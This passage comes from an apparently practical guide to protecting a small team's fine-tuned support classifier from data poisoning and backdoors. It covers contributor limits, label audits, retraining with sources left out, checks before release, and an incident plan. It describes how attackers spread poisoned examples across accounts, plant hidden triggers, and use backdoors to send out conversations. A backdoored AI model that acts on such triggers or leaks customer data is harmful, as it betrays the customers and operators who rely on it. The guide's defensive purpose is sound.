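A second person should approve every addition to the dataset. A script can show that person how many examples each source added, how the mix of categories changed and which existing labels changed. The reviewer then reads 20 new examples chosen at random. If 50 of 500 new examples are poisoned, the sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one. The reviewer still has to recognise it, which is unlikely if its label is correct. The script should also remove near-copies, since one account can use them to give the same example more influence on the model.

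A limit on each contributor makes some attacks harder without requiring anybody to recognise a bad example. If an attacker needs 90 poisoned examples and each account can supply at most 20, the attacker needs

$$\left\lceil \frac{90}{20} \right\rceil = 5$$

accounts, where the brackets mean rounding up.

| Poisoned examples needed | Accounts needed with a limit of 20 | Accounts needed with a limit of 5 |
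|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 4 |
| 50 | 3 | 10 |
| 90 | 5 | 18 |

If each account can contribute up to 20 training examples, an attack that needs ten or even 20 still takes only one account. Twenty were enough for Souly and colleagues at their highest learning rate. A limit of five would raise the number of accounts needed for 20 examples to four, but it would also discard more feedback from the team's most active users. Both limits are weak if anyone can open a free account in a minute. The team could accept training examples only from paying customers and count everyone at one company as a single contributor.

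The limit of 20 examples per person can't apply to contractors, because labelling 2,000 examples would require 100 of them. Assigning tickets at random offers some protection. If five people share a batch that contains 100 complaints about one product, a dishonest labeller who wants to hide those complaints will receive only about 20 of them. If labellers can choose their own tickets, the same person could take all 100.

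OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* suggests storing information from users in a searchable database, so that developers can change it without retraining the model. The team could keep users' corrections to help articles there instead of training on them, and delete any that turn out to be false, including any that an attacker planted.

### A test set and a label audit

Two members of the team label the same 300 tickets separately, without seeing the recorded labels, and then settle their disagreements. At 30 seconds per ticket, the labelling takes five hours in total, plus about an hour of discussion. Most of the tickets should be a random sample from all four sources. The rest should come from rare categories, which a random sample of 300 might miss completely.

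These labels stay out of training, and the contractors never see them. The label file also needs its own checksum. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a comparison is invalid if the reference data is itself poisoned. Accidental errors in that data spoil the comparison just as easily.

The team should calculate accuracy separately for each category, because this may reveal a failed backdoor. When *Poisoned Acoustics* tested a backdoor aimed at a rare category, the attack succeeded as often without the trigger as with it. Such an attack causes errors even on inputs without the trigger, which a hand-checked test set can reveal.

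For the label audit, the team runs confident learning on all 10,000 training examples and reads the 300 most suspicious, plus another 300 chosen at random. It needs the random sample because confident learning misses consistent mistakes. If the team also runs a poison filter, the team should read the flagged examples before deleting any, since most will probably be clean.

When reviewers correct a wrong label, they should also record who supplied it. Suppose one feedback account supplied 90 poisoned tickets, and three of them are in the random sample. The provenance table would show that all three of the account's sampled tickets were wrong. If honest contributors mislabel 10% of tickets and their mistakes are independent, an honest contributor would get all three wrong only one time in a thousand, which is reason enough to read the account's other 87 tickets.

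Limits on contributors make this pattern harder to see. An attacker with five accounts might supply 18 poisoned tickets from each, and the three in the sample would probably come from different accounts. Reviewers should also sort the errors by type. Three outage reports marked "routine", all with the same odd phrase, would then stand out even if they came from separate accounts.

### Retraining with one source left out

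Suppose the test set shows that the model sends many polite outage reports to the routine queue, and the team wants to know which source taught it to. It collects 100 polite reports that are certainly urgent and trains four more models, leaving out one source each time. The results might look like this:

| Source left out | Training examples | Polite outage reports marked "routine" |
|---|---|---|
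| None | 10,000 | 62 of 100 |
| Own tickets | 6,000 | 65 of 100 |
| Public dataset | 7,000 | 60 of 100 |
| Contractors | 8,000 | 11 of 100 |
| User feedback | 9,000 | 63 of 100 |

The error nearly disappears without the contractors' examples. Differences of two or three tickets mean little, because two training runs on identical data can differ by that much. To check whether the smaller dataset caused the drop, the team trains one more model after removing 2,000 examples at random from all four sources. If that model still gets about 60 wrong, the contractors' work is the likely cause of the error. The team can then filter the provenance table for polite outage reports and see which labellers marked them "routine".

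The behaviour may also persist whichever source the team leaves out. Two sources might each contain enough bad examples to cause it. If 90 poisoned tickets came from the contractors and another 90 from the feedback, removing either source would leave 90 in place. The team could test this by leaving out two sources at a time, which takes six runs. The behaviour might also come from the base model, which the team could test by fine-tuning a different base model on the same data.

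Even a clear result doesn't prove that the source contains bad examples. Clarke and colleagues found that some poisoned data had no effect until they added clean data of the same kind. In a case like that, removing the clean source would also make the behaviour disappear, so the team should treat the result as a guide to what to read first.

NIST describes a much finer version of this test, which Nelson and colleagues introduced for spam filters. It adds one example at a time and rejects any that lowers the model's accuracy. At two hours per run, testing 10,000 examples would take one graphics card more than two years. The test would also miss most backdoors, because they don't lower accuracy. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends comparing models trained on different subsets of the data, but warns that this may be impractical for lower-risk systems. With four sources and a small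 adapter, however, the comparison costs little.

### Comparing versions before release

The team runs its 300 test tickets through the new model, the previous one and the base model, and reads every ticket on which the new and previous models disagree. An overall score can hide these changes. If the new version fixes 15 tickets and breaks 12, accuracy rises by one percentage point, but the 12 might all be complaints about the same product.

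The base model needs a prompt that explains the categories, because it hasn't learned the team's labels. If the base model already shows an odd behaviour, the team's own data probably isn't the cause. The comparison should also include about 50 questions unrelated to support, since fine-tuning can change a model's honesty or tone on other subjects. If all three models have the same backdoor, comparing them won't reveal it.

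A second test varies the form of a ticket without changing its meaning. The team takes 20 urgent tickets and writes ten versions of each: twice as long, four times as long, in two other languages, in capitals, as a bulleted list, with a pasted error log, with a long email signature, in a formal tone and in a cheerful one. The model should label all 200 versions "urgent", so nobody has to label them again. A few mistakes are normal, but if the model labels 18 of the 20 formal versions "routine", the team should search its training data for formal tickets before releasing the model. Changing the length could also expose the kind of backdoor that Wen and colleagues planted.

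The team should also calculate accuracy separately for each data source, because a model that does well on contractor examples but badly on real customers' tickets has learned patterns specific to the contractors' work.

### The rule of three

Suppose the team reads 300 replies and finds none that promises a refund without permission. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean result satisfies

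$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = -3.0$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a team that runs 300 tests with no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. With 3,000 tests and no failures, the limit falls to 0.1%. If one of the 300 tests fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

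The limit applies only to tickets like those the team tested. If 15 of the 300 were in French, the team knows only that the failure rate for French tickets is below about 18%. Three hundred rewordings of one ticket don't count as 300 independent tests.

The assumption fails for a backdoor because an attacker doesn't send tickets at random. If the trigger appears by chance in one ticket in a million, the overall failure rate is about one in a million, so the 1% limit is correct. But an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every ticket and make the model fail every time. The 300 clean results don't rule out any backdoor whose trigger wasn't in the tests, and running 3,000 more ordinary tickets would hardly help.

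Some backdoors can be set off by accident because they don't need the exact trigger. Microsoft found that incomplete or altered versions of a trigger often activated the backdoors it tested, and that in some models one token of the original was enough. However, similar phrases mostly failed to activate the backdoor in the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned, so the team can't rely on finding a backdoor by luck.

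### Limits on the deployed model

The safest support model can only write drafts and suggest categories. If it has to use tools, each should do one narrow job, such as looking up orders for the customer who wrote the ticket, without access to the whole customer database. Ordinary program code should enforce these limits, because a backdoor or an injected instruction can make a model ignore its prompt. For example, an email tool that could send only to the address on the ticket would have blocked the backdoor that Wen and colleagues used to send out conversations.

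A person should approve refunds, account changes and deletions before the system carries them out. Reviewing thirty requests a day at one minute each would take half an hour. The team should reserve this step for actions that cost money or can't be undone, because people asked to approve hundreds of trivial actions would soon click "approve" without reading.

A chatbot's wrong reply can cause harm even if the chatbot has no tools. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) lists an Air Canada chatbot that misled a customer as an example incident. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence for small business* advises having a qualified person review a chatbot's legal, medical or financial advice before anyone acts on it. For the invented team, that would include replies about contracts and refunds.

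The team should log each ticket, the model's answer, the model version, any tool the model used and the person who approved the action. If the model behaves oddly, the team can then search the logs for other tickets that produced the same behaviour. The logs also contain customers' personal details, so the team should restrict access and delete old entries on a schedule.

The team should keep the previous model, along with the exact data, script and settings that produced it. Adapters are small, so storing several takes very little disk space. Restoring an earlier version helps only if the team trained it before the bad examples arrived, which the dates in the provenance table can show.

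### When the team suspects poisoning

A plan of one page is enough:

1. Turn off the model's tools and send affected tickets to a person.
2. Save copies of the model, the training data, the search index and the logs before anybody edits them.
3. Repeat the behaviour on about 20 tickets, with and without the suspected trigger, using the current, previous and base models.
4. Work out whether the cause is in the input, the search index, the base model or the fine-tuning data.
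5. Find the supplier of the bad examples and set aside everything from that supplier, including examples that look harmless.
6. Go back to a clean base model and fine-tune it on the remaining data, instead of training the suspect model further.
7. Change any passwords that may have leaked, check the logs for earlier harm and tell the customers it affected.
8. Add the failed tickets to the permanent test set.

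The fourth step is the hardest, but a few simple comparisons narrow it down.

| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The behaviour stops when the team turns off the search index | A false or altered help article |
| It happens only when a ticket contains instructions | Prompt injection |
| The base model also does it | The base model's training, or an altered download |
| Only the newest fine-tuned model does it | New training data or new settings |

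According to the NSA sheet, slow changes in performance usually indicate drift, meaning that real inputs have moved away from the training data, while abrupt changes are more likely to indicate an attack. This distinction is less helpful for the invented team. Its model changes only when the team retrains it, so honest labelling errors in a new batch also have a sudden effect. A product launch can also change the incoming tickets overnight, and a backdoor may cause no measurable change until someone uses it.

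### How official guidance compares

Most of these measures also appear in official guidance, usually written for larger organisations. The NSA sheet is mainly for defence companies, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The Australian Cyber Security Centre updated its supply-chain guidance in March 2026 and labels it as written for government and large organisations. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped write the NSA sheet and co-signed the Australian guidance. For wider advice on developing AI systems, the Australian guidance refers readers to the UK centre's own guidelines.

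| Official advice | From | What three people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep data in a signed database that preserves every entry | NSA | Use version control and stop training if a checksum differs |
| Sign each revision with quantum-resistant signatures | NSA | Have a second person approve each change |
| Use certified storage devices and secure processing hardware | NSA | Use encrypted disks and two-step logins |
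| Require data and model suppliers to certify that they know of no compromised data | NSA | Read the publisher's documentation and avoid unknown uploaders |
| Test outside data on dedicated, isolated systems | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Open it on a temporary machine with no customer data |
| Maintain a register of approved model versions | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Keep a one-page list |

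The advice on certification relies on bargaining power that a small team lacks. A government department can refuse to buy a model until its supplier answers questions, but three people who download a free model cannot do this because they have nobody to ask.

Some of the advice is doubtful for projects of any size. The NSA sheet says that adding clean data makes training more robust when there are few poisoned examples, because the clean ones outnumber them. That works against random labelling errors, or when the added clean examples contain the trigger. As general advice, it conflicts with the fine-tuning results from Souly and colleagues, in which extra clean data made little difference. The sheet also recommends detecting anomalies before training, which works only if the poison looks unusual.

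NIST's taxonomy describes attacks and the research on defending against them, so the team can use it to check for threats it has overlooked. NIST says that it may be better to prevent attacks on overall accuracy during training than to catch them during testing or use. Catching them late is less of a problem for a small team than for most, because retraining costs it a few dollars.

OWASP's advice on poisoning is closer to what a small software team already does. It recommends tracking where data came from, keeping versions of datasets, vetting suppliers and testing the model with deliberate attacks. It does not rank these measures, and it oddly lists federated learning, a way of training on data held in separate places, as a technique for testing a model. OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative* describes a longer guide from March 2026 that covers 21 risks and divides the measures for each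 into foundational, hardening and advanced levels. A small team could read only the foundational level.

The guidance for small firms, *Artificial intelligence for small business*, covers cloud tools such as ChatGPT but doesn't discuss fine-tuning or poisoned data. A small company that trains its own model therefore has to adapt advice meant for governments.

Official documents can also make attacks sound better established than they are. The Australian supply-chain guidance says joint reporting on AI data security confirmed that attackers are already poisoning training data. That reporting may be the NSA sheet, which calls two methods of poisoning web-scale datasets viable threats and explains how they work, but doesn't identify a victim.

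### Labels first or supply-chain checks first

It makes sense to start with label quality because the team almost certainly has wrong labels already, and may well have about a thousand, while it may never face an attacker. The team can also measure the benefit of better labels. Suppose the desk handles 2,000 tickets a month, correcting the labels raises accuracy by two percentage points, and each misrouted ticket wastes five minutes. The team would save more than three hours a month and recover the 14 hours it spent on the test set and the audit in a little over four months. The same work also finds crude label flipping.

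The argument for starting with the supply chain is that one malicious model file could expose every customer record on the computer that loads it. Stolen data can't be recovered, while a wrong label can be fixed later. The checks are also cheap. If two hours of work cost $100 and a breach would cost $50,000, the checks are worthwhile as long as they reduce the chance of a breach by more than 0.2 percentage points. That threshold is low, though nobody has measured the chance of a breach for a small team.

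For the invented team, the argument for securing model files first is stronger for the first two hours, and the argument for correcting labels is stronger after that. Choosing a safe file format, downloading from the original publisher and recording a checksum remove most of the risk from malicious files, and further supply-chain work soon helps less. Correcting labels can keep improving the model for many more hours. A team that fine-tunes through a hosted service and never downloads a model file can start with the labels, but one that wants to use a stranger's adapter should decide whether to do so before correcting any tickets.
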